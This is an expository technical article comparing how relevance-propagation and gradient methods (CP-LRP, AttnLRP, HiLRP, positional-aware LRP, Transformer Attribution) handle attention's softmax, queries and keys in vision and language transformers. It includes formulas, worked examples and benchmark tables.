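The example shows that operator variation can be much larger than the rest of the derivative, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in trained attention layers. If a slight change to an image does shift the model's attention, the operator variation describes real behaviour of the model that the map leaves out.

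Fixing $L$ does not produce a clean pixel heatmap by itself. In the example images that Wróbel and colleagues show, the maps at this stage still have a grid pattern from the patches. DAVE therefore averages over 50 altered copies of the image, with random flips, rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to a tenth of the image's size, and some noise. It computes the weights for each copy, undoes the flip, rotation and shift, and multiplies the average by the original pixels:

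$$\mathrm{DAVE}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\Big[\tau^{-1}\big(w(\tau(x+\epsilon))\big)\Big]\odot x$$

where $\tau$ is the random movement, $\epsilon$ the noise, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The network recomputes its attention for every copy, so the average reflects how attention varies for similar images. Even so, no patch gets credit for attracting attention.

The averaging takes 50 forward and backward passes instead of one. It also loses exact conservation, because it multiplies weights from altered images by the pixels of the original. DAVE's benchmark scores measure the fixed attention and the averaging together, so they do not isolate the fixed attention's contribution.

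### The composite alpha-beta rule

With the proportional rule, it makes no difference whether one treats the attention weights and the value layer as two steps or as one. With the alpha-beta rule it does, and *Playing the Network Backward* merges them. Inserting the value layer into $O = AV$ gives

$$O_{jp} = \sum_{i,e} A_{ji}\,X_{ie}W_{ep} + b_p$$

where $e$ numbers the components of a token. If $A$ is fixed, this is one linear layer with the weights $A_{ji}W_{ep}$. Attention weights are never negative, so the sign of each contribution depends only on $X_{ie}W_{ep}$. The composite rule is the alpha-beta rule for this merged layer:

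$$R(X_{ie}) = \sum_{j,p}\left(\alpha\,\frac{A_{ji}(X_{ie}W_{ep})^+}{Z^+_{jp}} - \beta\,\frac{A_{ji}(X_{ie}W_{ep})^-}{Z^-_{jp}}\right)R_{jp}$$

$$Z^{\pm}_{jp} = \sum_{k,e}A_{jk}(X_{ke}W_{ep})^{\pm} + b_p^{\pm}$$

A small example shows why the merging matters. Suppose a token attends to two tokens with weight 0.5 each, and every value has a single component. Token 1 has two inputs that contribute 3 and −1 to its value, so its value is 2. Token 2 has two inputs that contribute 1 and −2, so its value is −1. The output is $0.5 \cdot 2 - 0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.5$. Let the output's relevance be 1, with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and no bias.

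| Input | Contribution to the output | Proportional rule | Alpha-beta, composite | Alpha-beta, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1, first | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Token 1, second | −0.5 | −1 | −0.33 | −2 |
| Token 2, first | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Token 2, second | −1 | −2 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three versions conserve the total, but the two-step version gets both signs wrong for token 2. The token's first input raised the output but receives −2, and its second input lowered the output but receives 1. The signs are wrong because token 2's value has negative relevance after the first step, and the second step multiplies the positive contributions by that negative number. The composite rule keeps the signs correct because it never assigns relevance to the combined value.

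*Playing the Network Backward* derives the rule from a game in which two players move backward through the network from the class score to the input. At an attention block, a player chooses which token to visit next. The payoff is higher for tokens with larger value contributions, but is reduced when the player's strategy departs from the attention weights. The best strategy is to visit token $i$ with probability proportional to $A_{ji}$ times its contribution. A separate "oracle" player supplies the attention weights and acts only in the forward pass, so no path enters the queries or keys.

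The paper proves that an input's relevance under the composite rule equals the signed, weighted sum of the paths that reach it. This does not prove that $A$ ought to be fixed, because the game's oracle already fixes it. The paper calls the fixed attention matrix "a modeling assumption about the explanation question", not a theorem about queries and keys.

In the backward pass, one of the paper's variants multiplies each attention weight by $\exp(\lambda s_i)$ and rescales the row to sum to one. Here $s_i$ estimates how much token $i$'s query varies when the image contains noise, and $\lambda$ is negative, so less relevance reaches tokens with unstable queries. The configuration that localised objects best in the paper's tests uses this variant with $\lambda = -10$. Its score therefore does not measure strict value-only propagation, because relevance is propagated through attention weights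 that the model never used.

### The argument for holding attention fixed

Once the network has processed an image, the attention weights $A$ are fixed, so the output $O = AV$ is linear in the values $V$. Value-only propagation can therefore divide $O$ among the values without approximation and without a bias term like the one that arises when propagating through the softmax.

The choice also depends on the purpose of the explanation. LRP divides up a score that the network has already produced. One needs to know how $A$ would change only to work out how the score would change for a slightly different image, which is a separate question. Wróbel and colleagues likewise say that they want to explain the transformation behind a specific prediction, not the model's sensitivity to tiny changes.

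These two points do not rule out giving credit to the attention weights, because an equal split between weight and value also divides the existing score exactly. To conclude that only the value should get credit, the argument also needs the premise that an attention weight controls how much content passes through but supplies none itself. If a patch's value carries evidence of fur, a larger weight passes on more of that evidence, but no weight can turn it into evidence of feathers.

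The disagreement is mainly over this last premise. It fits the usual description of attention, but the arithmetic does not require it. Attention multiplies each value by a weight, and neither factor contributes anything without the other, so a value with a weight of zero has no effect. Someone who thinks that finding the right patch is part of the evidence has no reason to accept the premise.

Value-only propagation takes the attention weights as given and traces which tokens' content drove the output. This is often the right approach. For example, to find out whether a classifier relies on a watermark, it may be enough to know that content from the watermark reached the class token. The approach is too narrow if we suspect that the watermark makes the model attend to some other part of the image.

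### Objections and replies

The most direct objection is that query and key neurons always receive zero relevance. Neurons elsewhere in the network can also receive zero relevance as a result. Suppose a neuron in an early MLP detects eyes, and later layers use its output only to compute keys, so that other tokens attend to patches with eyes. Switching the neuron off could change the prediction, yet its relevance is zero.

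The objection matters most to people who want to explain a model's internals as well as its input. Achtibat and colleagues, for example, use relevance to find and manipulate hidden neurons. They say Ali and colleagues improved considerably on earlier rules, but object that stopping relevance at the softmax does not solve the problem of applying LRP to non-linear operations. They also consider the resulting explanations less faithful.

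A related objection is that the heatmap does not show why the model attended to a patch. In the earlier example of the dog on a leash, the leash made the class token attend to the dog's face. Value-only propagation credits the leash only with the little content it supplied itself, and credits the face with everything that the shift of attention brought in. The heatmap correctly shows where the content came from, but it could mislead someone who wants to know what would happen without the leash.

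Defenders can reply that value-only propagation is stable because it never divides by a logit and never has to assign the softmax's bias term to anything. It avoided the explosion in the Mount Everest test, but so did AttnLRP, so stability is an advantage only over the early repairs.

Value-only propagation is also faster. On the film reviews, fixing the attention weights cut the average time for an explanation from 0.017 to 0.014 seconds, because the software no longer computed derivatives through the softmax, queries and keys. Both treatments need only one backward pass, so the saving is too small to be a reason to choose one over the other.

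Conservation is a stronger reply, and there is some evidence for it. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer, to recognise individual gorillas. They trained a linear classifier to read a gorilla's sex from the model's activations, and used LRP heatmaps to see which parts of a photograph mattered. For the attention blocks they chose CP-LRP over the full uniform rule, which splits relevance equally between the two factors of each product. They report that CP-LRP conserved relevance substantially better on their model, but give no figures.

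This finding agrees with the theory, since the uniform rule sends half of a head's relevance into the attention weights, where the softmax's bias term can absorb much of it. For the single head analysed in the previous section, the total below the attention block would be $\tfrac12\,(O + \mathrm{Cov}_A(s,v))$ instead of $O$. However, better conservation does not make the CP-LRP heatmap more accurate. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the bias term should keep its share, so by their account the missing relevance is not an error.

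In the gorilla study's photographs of females nursing an infant, relevance often fell on the infant, which suggests that the classifier may use the infant as a shortcut for "female". A map of contributing content can reveal this kind of shortcut without explaining the attention pattern.

Conservation within attention does not guarantee conservation in the whole model. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing LRP methods for transformers violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding. In a standard ViT, the relevance assigned to the learned position vectors never reaches the pixels. Some other transformers encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so value-only propagation gives position no relevance, even if position determines where the model attends.

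Researchers can use either treatment in LXT, the software library that Achtibat and colleagues released with AttnLRP, because it also includes CP-LRP. LXT's *Quickstart* mentions CP-LRP as an option for GPT-2, an older language model whose output scores are mostly negative, which can reverse the signs in a heatmap. The recommendation comes from *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

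### Frozen attention in language models

Researchers at Anthropic use the same convention to study language models. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs, which trace a model's output back through features, internal units that tend to respond to recognisable concepts. They froze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators so that the direct effect of one feature on another became linear. The graphs therefore showed which features passed information on, but not why a head attended to a particular token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this gap later that year in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Because an attention logit is a dot product, they could split it into terms for pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. These terms explain the logit rather than the model's output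 score, so they add to the frozen-attention graph without reducing the relevance assigned to the values.

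## Relevance rules for the softmax and the query-key product

AttnLRP sends relevance through every operation in the attention block, so a patch can get credit for attracting attention as well as for the content it supplies. Achtibat and colleagues derive the rules from one recipe. They replace each operation with a linear approximation and give each input $x_i$ the relevance of its own linear term:

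$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{y_j}$$

The recipe does not specify whether the bias term, the part of $y_j$ that the linear terms do not cover, keeps its share of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues let it keep its share in the softmax, for the reason given earlier. They want no bias term in a product, because a product is zero when its inputs are zero.

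### The uniform rule for products

Take a product of $N$ inputs, $y = x_1x_2\cdots x_N$. The derivative with respect to $x_i$ is the product of all the other inputs, and multiplying it by $x_i$ gives back $y$. The $N$ linear terms therefore add up to $Ny$, and the bias term has to be $-(N-1)\,y$ to make up the difference. Dividing it equally among the inputs leaves each with

$$y - \frac{(N-1)\,y}{N} = \frac{y}{N}$$

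so each input receives $R/N$. Dropping the bias term and rescaling gives the same result, because the linear terms are all equal. This is the uniform rule. With two factors, each gets half.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, gives the same answer. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each input the average change it causes. If a missing factor counts as zero, the product stays at zero until the last factor is added, and that factor gets credit for all of $y$. Each factor comes last in one $N$-th of the orders, so each gets $y/N$.

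This second argument depends on treating zero as the "missing" value. That is natural for a token's value vector but less so for an attention weight, since the softmax never outputs zero. Suppose instead that a missing attention weight means equal attention to all tokens, $\bar a = 1/N$, where $N$ is now the number of tokens. For a weight $a$ and a value $v$, the Shapley shares become

$$\text{weight: } \tfrac12\,(a-\bar a)\,v, \qquad \text{value: } \tfrac12\,(a+\bar a)\,v$$

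For a token with exactly average attention, all the credit then goes to the value, as in value-only propagation, while for a token with far more than average attention, the credit is split almost equally, as in the uniform rule. So the Shapley argument supports the equal split only if one already accepts the zero baseline. The split also depends on how one writes the computation, since treating $abc$ as $(ab)c$ gives $c$ half the credit instead of a third.

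The product of attention weights and values is a sum of such products, $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$. AttnLRP first divides the relevance $R_{jp}$ among the terms of the sum with the epsilon rule and then halves each term's share:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}, \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}$$

The 2 in the denominator cancels the doubling that the plain epsilon rule causes, so this step conserves relevance apart from the small amount lost to $\varepsilon$. For the same incoming relevance, each value receives half of what value-only propagation would give it, and the other half goes to the attention weights.

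### The softmax rule

Consider one row of attention, with logits $s_i$, weights $A_i$, and relevances $R(A_i)$ that have just arrived from the product. Putting the softmax derivatives into the recipe gives the messages to logit $i$, first from its own token's weight and then from the weight of another token $j$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow i} = s_i\,(1-A_i)\,R(A_i), \qquad R_{i\leftarrow j} = -\,s_i A_i\,R(A_j)\quad (j\neq i)$$

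The division by the output has disappeared, because each derivative contains the output as a factor. Adding up the messages gives the softmax rule:

$$R(s_i) = s_i\Big(R(A_i) - A_i\sum_j R(A_j)\Big)$$

Achtibat and colleagues write the rule as $R_i = x_i\,(R_i' - s_i\sum_j R_j')$, where $x$ denotes the logits, $s$ the softmax outputs, and $R'$ the incoming relevance.

The bracket compares the relevance of a token's weight with the relevance it would have if the row's relevance were divided in proportion to attention. If the row's total relevance is positive, a token with 20 per cent of the attention has a positive bracket when it has 30 per cent of the relevance and a negative one when it has 10 per cent. If all tokens have the same value vector, every bracket is zero and no logit receives relevance, which is sensible because moving attention between identical values would not change the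 output.

The factor $s_i$ in front gives zero relevance to a logit of zero, which avoids the explosion that the identity rule caused.

### From the logits to the queries and keys

A logit is another sum of products, $s_{ji} = \sum_c q_{jc}k_{ic}/\sqrt d$, where $c$ numbers the components of the query and key. Applying the combined rule a second time gives each component half of its term's share. Write $D_{ji}$ for the bracket in the softmax rule, so that $R(s_{ji}) = s_{ji}D_{ji}$. The logit then cancels, and with a negligible $\varepsilon$

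$$R(q_{jc}) = \frac12\sum_i \frac{q_{jc}k_{ic}}{\sqrt d}\,D_{ji}, \qquad R(k_{ic}) = \frac12\sum_j \frac{q_{jc}k_{ic}}{\sqrt d}\,D_{ji}$$

A token's key receives relevance from every token that could attend to it, and its query receives relevance from every token it could attend to. The linear layers that compute the query, key and value pass the relevance of all three back to the token, where it adds up.

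In the example of the dog on a leash, AttnLRP can assign relevance to the class token's query for shifting attention to the dog's face. Some of that relevance then propagates back to the early layer and from there to the leash.

### How much the bias term absorbs

The totals below for each step are for a single head with scalar values and an output $O$ whose relevance is also $O$. As before, $\mathrm{Cov}_A(s,v)$ is the covariance of logits and values under the attention weights.

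| After passing back through | Values | Rest of the attention computation | Absorbed by the bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product of weights and values | $\tfrac12 O$ | $\tfrac12 O$, in the attention weights | 0 |
| The softmax | $\tfrac12 O$ | $\tfrac12\mathrm{Cov}_A(s,v)$, in the logits | $\tfrac12\,(O-\mathrm{Cov}_A(s,v))$ |
| The query-key product | $\tfrac12 O$ | $\tfrac14\mathrm{Cov}_A(s,v)$ in the query, the same in the keys | $\tfrac12\,(O-\mathrm{Cov}_A(s,v))$ |

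AttnLRP conserves relevance in the sense that each row adds up to $O$ if one counts the bias term in the same way as the learned bias of a linear layer. However, the relevance that reaches the pixels does not add up to the class score, so one cannot read a patch's relevance as a fraction of that score.

The softmax's bias term is only partly comparable to a learned bias. A learned bias is the same for every image, whereas the softmax's bias term changes with the logits and includes the error of the linear approximation. Suppose one of 197 tokens has a logit of 10 and the others have logits of zero. That token's weight is 0.991, of which the rule attributes 0.09 to the logits and 0.90 to the bias term. With all logits at zero, the weight would be only 1/197, or about 0.005. The argument from zero logits therefore justifies a small bias term, but here the rule attributes most of the weight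 to no input, even though the logits produced it.

Achtibat and colleagues discuss this saturation for softmax functions outside attention. If one output is close to 1, the derivatives vanish and relevance stops propagating. They therefore start from the raw class score. To explain the final probabilities instead, they suggest first flattening them by dividing the scores by a larger constant. They consider the problem solved inside attention, because the values still receive relevance and the rule then behaves much like CP-LRP. However, while the rule gives the same pattern of relevance among the values as CP-LRP, it does so at half the strength. The residual connection around the block loses no relevance, so heads with very sharp attention count for less in the final map than they would under CP-LRP.

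### Where rules and gradients coincide

The recipe does not specify where to linearise each operation. Achtibat and colleagues note that linearising an operation at its actual input gives exactly Gradient×Input, and they do this for the softmax. Their softmax rule is therefore the ordinary softmax derivative written in LRP notation, and standard backpropagation can compute it without changes to the softmax code.

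What distinguishes AttnLRP from plain Gradient×Input is the treatment of the other operations:

| Operation | Linearised at | Bias term | Change to ordinary backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | The actual logits | Keeps its share | None |
| Product of two inputs | The actual inputs | Divided equally or dropped | Halve the derivative for each factor |
| Division by the standard deviation | Zero | Divided equally or dropped | Hold the standard deviation constant |

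The halving multiplies the derivatives for the values by one half and those for the queries and keys by one quarter. Relative to the values, queries and keys therefore receive half as much relevance in AttnLRP as in plain Gradient×Input. For the single head above, the ratio of query-key relevance to value relevance is $\mathrm{Cov}_A(s,v)/O$ instead of $2\,\mathrm{Cov}_A(s,v)/O$.

Some later work describes the method in these terms from the start. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies it to trained forecasting models, multiplies the input by a gradient computed with small local changes to the backward pass at attention, normalisation and non-linear layers. AttnLRP and Gradient×Input treat the softmax identically, so calling the first "rule-based" and the second "gradient-based" is misleading there.

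### A positive-only softmax rule for vision transformers

Achtibat and colleagues found that heatmaps for language models had little visible noise, while those for vision transformers had a lot. They suspect that the discrete nature of text explains the difference. To reduce the noise, they tried epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta and positive-only rules on different kinds of layer, and found that the same combination worked best for both AttnLRP and CP-LRP. It uses the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ for the layer that turns patches into tokens, the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.05$ for linear layers outside attention, and the epsilon rule for linear layers inside the attention block.

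They also propose a similar change to the softmax. The softmax's output is always positive, so they use the z-plus rule, the limit of the gamma rule for very large $\gamma$, which counts only positive contributions. With $J_{ji} = \partial A_j/\partial s_i$ and the bias term $\tilde b_j = A_j\,(1-s_j+\bar s)$, the rule becomes

$$R(s_i) = \sum_j \frac{(J_{ji}\,s_i)^+}{\sum_k (J_{jk}\,s_k)^+ + \tilde b_j^+}\;R(A_j)$$

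The fractions are nonnegative and, for a given $j$, add up to at most 1, so this step cannot enlarge relevance. It also drops some information, because a positive logit raises its own token's weight and lowers all the others, but only the first effect counts as a positive contribution. The logit of a distracting patch therefore no longer receives the messages for reducing the attention on other patches.

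Achtibat and colleagues say that this variant takes more computation than the simple softmax rule, which needs one sum for each row of the attention matrix. A direct implementation calculates 197 × 197 derivatives for each of a head's 197 rows, about 7.6 million numbers compared with 38,809 attention weights. A better implementation could avoid much of this work, because the sign of each contribution follows from the sign of its logit. But the rule would still need its own code, since ordinary backpropagation no longer computes it.

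For users who care about speed, AttnLRP's developers recommend stopping relevance at the softmax, as CP-LRP does, and using AttnLRP's rules for the rest of the model. They add that this also removes a source of noisy gradients, and that the two treatments differ only minimally in faithfulness on standard vision transformers. Although they developed the query-key rules, they regard the softmax rule as optional for heatmaps of ordinary image classifiers.

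### Relevance for query and key neurons

The case for the rule is stronger when the aim is to study the network's internals. Unlike CP-LRP, AttnLRP assigns relevance to query and key neurons, and does so in the same backward pass that produces the heatmap, so a researcher can rank these neurons and look for the ones that influenced attention. Neurons in lower layers, such as the eye detector described earlier, also receive relevance through the queries and keys.

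Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated the general approach on Phi-1.5, a small language model. They asked which neurons mattered when the model continued a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". One neuron in layer 17 stood out, and the texts that activated it most were about cold places and winter. They switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron in layer 18 that they had found with a prompt about sweets. The model then wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

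However, both neurons were in the MLPs, and CP-LRP can also assign relevance to MLP neurons. The experiment shows that relevance can be used to find neurons that control the output, but it does not test whether the relevance of query and key neurons is accurate. Achtibat and colleagues leave the study of query and key layers in vision transformers to future work.

That work will require care in interpreting the relevance of individual key neurons. The key layer of a standard ViT has a learned bias, which adds the same amount to every logit in a row. This shift doesn't change the softmax, so the bias has no effect on the model's output. But AttnLRP multiplies by each key component's value, including the bias, to calculate its relevance, so the bias changes the relevance of a key neuron at each token. These changes cancel when summed over all tokens, and they don't affect the relevance that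 the tokens receive. A neuron's total relevance over all tokens is therefore safer to interpret than its relevance at a single token.

### HiLRP

Many newer vision transformers are hierarchical: they merge neighbouring patches as the image passes through the network, and often restrict attention to small windows or replace the softmax with a cheaper operation. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, extend relevance propagation to these models. They break attention and patch merging down into four basic operations, or primitives, and give each one a rule:

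| Primitive | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value layers, patch merging | Epsilon or gamma rule |
| Product of two inputs | $QK^\top$, $AV$ | Split equally, or hold one factor constant |
| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, LayerNorm | Hold the denominator or gate constant |
| Reordering | Dividing tokens into heads or windows | Copy relevance to the original position |

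If each step conserves relevance, so does any sequence of steps. A new architecture built from the four primitives needs no new derivation.

HiLRP builds on AttnLRP's software, and its rule for products allows the equal split. But the version that Nishankar and colleagues use detaches $A$ before multiplying it by $V$, and also detaches the denominators of the normalisation layers. This version therefore propagates relevance only through the values in the attention block, even though HiLRP's list of primitives covers the whole computation.

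Nishankar and colleagues chose CP-LRP for conservation. In their ablation, it retained 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29. The gorilla study found a difference in the same direction. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that AttnLRP produces a heuristic with enhanced contrast rather than a decomposition of the class score, although on AttnLRP's own accounting the missing 0.71 belongs largely to bias terms. They also report that AttnLRP's softmax rule localised objects better than CP-LRP on ViT-B, but with more than twice the conservation error.

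The main comparison covers hierarchical models. The baseline is AttnLRP, with ordinary gradients for layers it has no rule for. The pointing score is the share of images in which the most relevant pixel lies on the object, and the total is the summed relevance of all pixels divided by the class score.

| Model | Pointing, AttnLRP | Pointing, HiLRP | Total, AttnLRP | Total, HiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
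| Swin-B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The zeros come mainly from normalisation layers without a rule, which absorb nearly all the relevance for the reason derived earlier for LayerNorm. They are not evidence against sending relevance through the softmax. It is easy to miss a layer because a software library can define its own version of it, and the modified rule then isn't applied to that version, with no error message. HiLRP therefore checks every normalisation layer and stops if one still uses ordinary derivatives. HiLRP's own totals are also well below 1 on most of these models, which Nishankar and colleagues attribute to the gamma rule in the patch embedding and convolutional layers.

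The two non-hierarchical models in the benchmark come closer to a test of the attention rule. On ViT-B, AttnLRP scored 0.78 and HiLRP 0.70. On DeiT-B, which has the same design but was trained differently, AttnLRP scored 0.84 and HiLRP 0.90. With 100 images per model, AttnLRP led by eight images on ViT-B and HiLRP by six on DeiT-B, differences too small to favour either treatment.

Nishankar and colleagues also compared heatmaps with Shapley values, which they estimated by removing image segments. The rank correlation for HiLRP was 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM, an older method that weights a late layer's feature maps by their gradients, scored nearly as high on the first two models but only 0.08 on the third. The test did not include AttnLRP, so it doesn't settle which attention rule to use either.

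### Positional encodings

Attention in a transformer does not by itself account for the order or position of its inputs, so the network has to add information about where each patch belongs. *Revisiting LRP* proposes positional-aware LRP, which treats each patch's position as a separate input from its content. The method adds rules to AttnLRP that propagate relevance to the position inputs.

In a standard ViT, the first layer receives the sum of the patch's content $E_i$ and a learned position vector $P_i$. The new rule divides the relevance of the sum $z_i = E_i + P_i$ in proportion, component by component:

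$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}$$

This works with any treatment of attention, because the addition happens before the first attention block.

Rotary encodings are different. They multiply each query and key by a rotation matrix $T_i$ that depends on the token's position, and they do so in every layer. The logit between tokens $j$ and $i$ is then

$$s_{ji} = \frac{(T_jq_j)\cdot(T_ik_i)}{\sqrt d} = \frac{q_j^\top\,T_j^\top T_i\,k_i}{\sqrt d}$$

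The product $T_j^\top T_i$ depends only on the distance between the two positions, which is the purpose of the design. The values stay unrotated, so position can influence the output only by changing where tokens attend, which is why value-only propagation gives it no relevance. With AttnLRP, the rotated queries and keys do have relevance, and half of it goes to the rotation under the uniform rule:

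$$R(T_i) = \tfrac12\,R(T_iq_i) + \tfrac12\,R(T_ik_i)$$

Each layer has its own rotations and therefore its own positional relevance. For the final map, *Revisiting LRP* sums the positive components of a token's content relevance and of its positional relevance from all layers, and discards the negative ones. The map therefore omits evidence against the class, and its total no longer equals the class score, even where the individual rules conserve relevance.

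The vision experiments used three sizes of DeiT. One test masks the least relevant pixels first, and accuracy should stay high if the explanation is good. The other masks the most relevant pixels first, and accuracy should fall quickly, so a lower score is better. The columns below for these two tests use maps that explain the predicted class. The last column compares each map with a hand-drawn outline of the object and gives the mean ratio of their overlap to their combined area.

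| Model | Method | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | AttnLRP | 52.2 | 10.8 | 50.1 |
| Base | Positional-aware LRP | 55.0 | 9.9 | 51.4 |
| Small | AttnLRP | 50.7 | 10.5 | 50.0 |
| Small | Positional-aware LRP | 53.5 | 9.1 | 51.7 |
| Tiny | AttnLRP | 43.8 | 2.8 | 52.9 |
| Tiny | Positional-aware LRP | 50.1 | 3.6 | 55.9 |

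Positional-aware LRP did better in every comparison except on the smallest model when the most relevant pixels were removed first. When the maps explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, it also did worse on that test with the Base model, by 9.2 to 8.0. It correctly classified 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points more pixels as object or background.

This experiment does not test propagation through queries and keys. DeiT adds its position vectors at the input, so only the first of the two rules applies, and the baseline already propagates relevance through the softmax. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from position. If the signs were kept, adding $R(P_i)$ and $R(E_i)$ would restore the relevance of the token that enters the first layer, which AttnLRP already provides. The improvement could come partly from the extra relevance at that level and partly from discarding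 negative components.

An ablation on LLaMa 2-7b, a language model with rotary encodings, suggests that the method of summing positional relevance matters a great deal. In a test on film reviews where higher is better, AttnLRP scored 0.779 and positional-aware LRP scored 0.796. Without the separate positive sums for each layer, positional-aware LRP fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP. Carrying relevance to the rotations therefore improved the explanation on this measure only when negative positional relevance could not cancel the positive.

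## Gradients through queries and keys

Gradient-based methods can treat queries and keys differently. The gradient fallback sends an ordinary derivative through the whole attention block. Gradient-weighted attention maps use derivatives only to set how much each attention weight counts. A third group, which includes LibraGrad, first cuts or rescales some of the derivative's paths.

### The gradient fallback

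In a backward pass that otherwise follows LRP rules, the gradient fallback treats the attention block as a single component and applies Gradient×Input to it. If a relevance of $R_{jp}$ arrives at the output $O_{jp}$, token $i$ receives

$$R(x_i) = x_i \cdot \sum_{j,p} \frac{\partial O_{jp}}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{R_{jp}}{O_{jp}}$$

The derivative covers the values, queries and keys together, so the fallback needs no rule for the softmax and works with any differentiable attention. Software may also apply it automatically when it has no rule for a layer. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, gives AttnLRP scores only for ViT-B/16 because the toolbox had no attention rule for the other models. A poor score on those models could have come from running the wrong algorithm. The HiLRP benchmark, by contrast, ran AttnLRP with ordinary gradients in layers that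 had no rule.

There is a reasonable case for the fallback, because when an image changes very slightly, the ordinary gradient correctly predicts the change in the class score, including the part caused by shifts in attention. But an explanation usually has to account for the whole score, and a derivative describes only the effect of a small change.

The logit derivative from the earlier analysis of a single head shows this well:

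$$\frac{\partial O}{\partial s_i} = A_i\,(v_i - O)$$

Raising a token's logit moves the output towards that token's value, because the extra attention comes from all the other tokens. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 2, 5 and −1, so that the output is 2.3. The derivatives of the output with respect to the three logits are −0.21, 0.54 and −0.33. The first token contributes 1.4 to the output, more than any other, but its derivative is negative because raising its logit takes attention away from the second token.

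For whole value vectors, the derivative of the class score with respect to the attention logit from token $j$ to token $i$ is $A_{ji}\,(v_i - o_j)\cdot g_j$, where $o_j$ is the head's output for token $j$ and $g_j$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to that output. A logit therefore matters only if the value $v_i$ differs from the current mixture $o_j$ in a direction that affects the class score.

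The derivative vanishes when attention saturates. With only two tokens it becomes

$$\frac{\partial O}{\partial s_1} = A_1\,(1 - A_1)\,(v_1 - v_2)$$

The factor $A_1(1-A_1)$ is 0.25 when attention is evenly divided and 0.0099 when the first token has 99 per cent of it, about 25 times smaller. But the first token gets 99 per cent only because its key matches the query so well. With logits of 4.6 and 0, Gradient×Input gives the logits a combined relevance of $0.046\,(v_1 - v_2)$. Setting both logits to zero would change the output by $0.49\,(v_1 - v_2)$, more than ten times as much. The fallback therefore gives queries and keys the most relevance in heads whose attention is divided, and very little in heads that attend almost entirely to one token.

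### Noise over many layers

In a deep network, the derivatives of many layers multiply. At each attention block, a path back to the image can go through the residual connection, the values, the queries or the keys. Over 12 layers, this gives $4^{12}$ (about 16.8 million) types of path, not counting different tokens, heads and MLPs. Holding the attention weights constant leaves only the residual connection and the values, which reduces the number to $2^{12}$ (4,096).

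The query and key paths contain factors such as $v_i - o_j$, which can point in any direction and change as attention changes. When many large terms of opposite sign nearly cancel, a small change to the image can alter the sum completely. Two almost identical images can then have almost unrelated gradients, even if the network gives them the same score. Researchers call this gradient shattering. Residual connections weaken the effect but do not remove it.

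*Playing the Network Backward* measures this instability as the largest change in a heatmap when the image changes slightly. On ViT-B/16, the plain gradient scored 1.290. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image, reduced this to 0.597. AttnLRP scored 0.456, and the composite alpha-beta rule, which propagates relevance through values only, scored 0.166.

Queries and keys do not explain the whole difference. AttnLRP uses the same softmax derivative as the plain gradient and is still far more stable, so much of the instability must come from other layers or from how the methods treat them. The composite rule also changes the linear layers. A cleaner test in the same paper changed only how the attention block was treated, and the gradient fallback localised objects less well than the composite rule.

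### Gradient-weighted attention maps

The best-known gradient methods for vision transformers take their heatmaps from the attention matrices rather than from the relevance of the pixels. They combine the matrices of all layers into one map, using gradients to determine which entries matter for the class.

The LRP rules of Chefer and colleagues from 2020 serve this purpose. Their full method, often called Transformer Attribution, computes two things for every attention matrix: its LRP relevance $R^{A}$ and its gradient $\nabla A = \partial f/\partial A$. It multiplies them entry by entry, sets negative products to zero, and averages the result over the heads. With layers numbered from the input, the formulas are

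$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\big(\nabla A^{(l,h)} \odot R^{A^{(l,h)}}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection. The class token's row of $C$ has one score for each patch. The method arranges these scores in the patch grid and interpolates them to the size of the image.

The gradient makes the map specific to a class. Chefer and colleagues found that, without it, LRP gave almost the same heatmap for every class. When they replaced the gradient with the attention matrix, the map's overlap with the object fell from 62.0 to 59.9 per cent. Using only the last layer had almost the same effect, while using only a layer near the input reduced the overlap to 39.1 per cent. Most of the useful information was therefore in the last attention layer.

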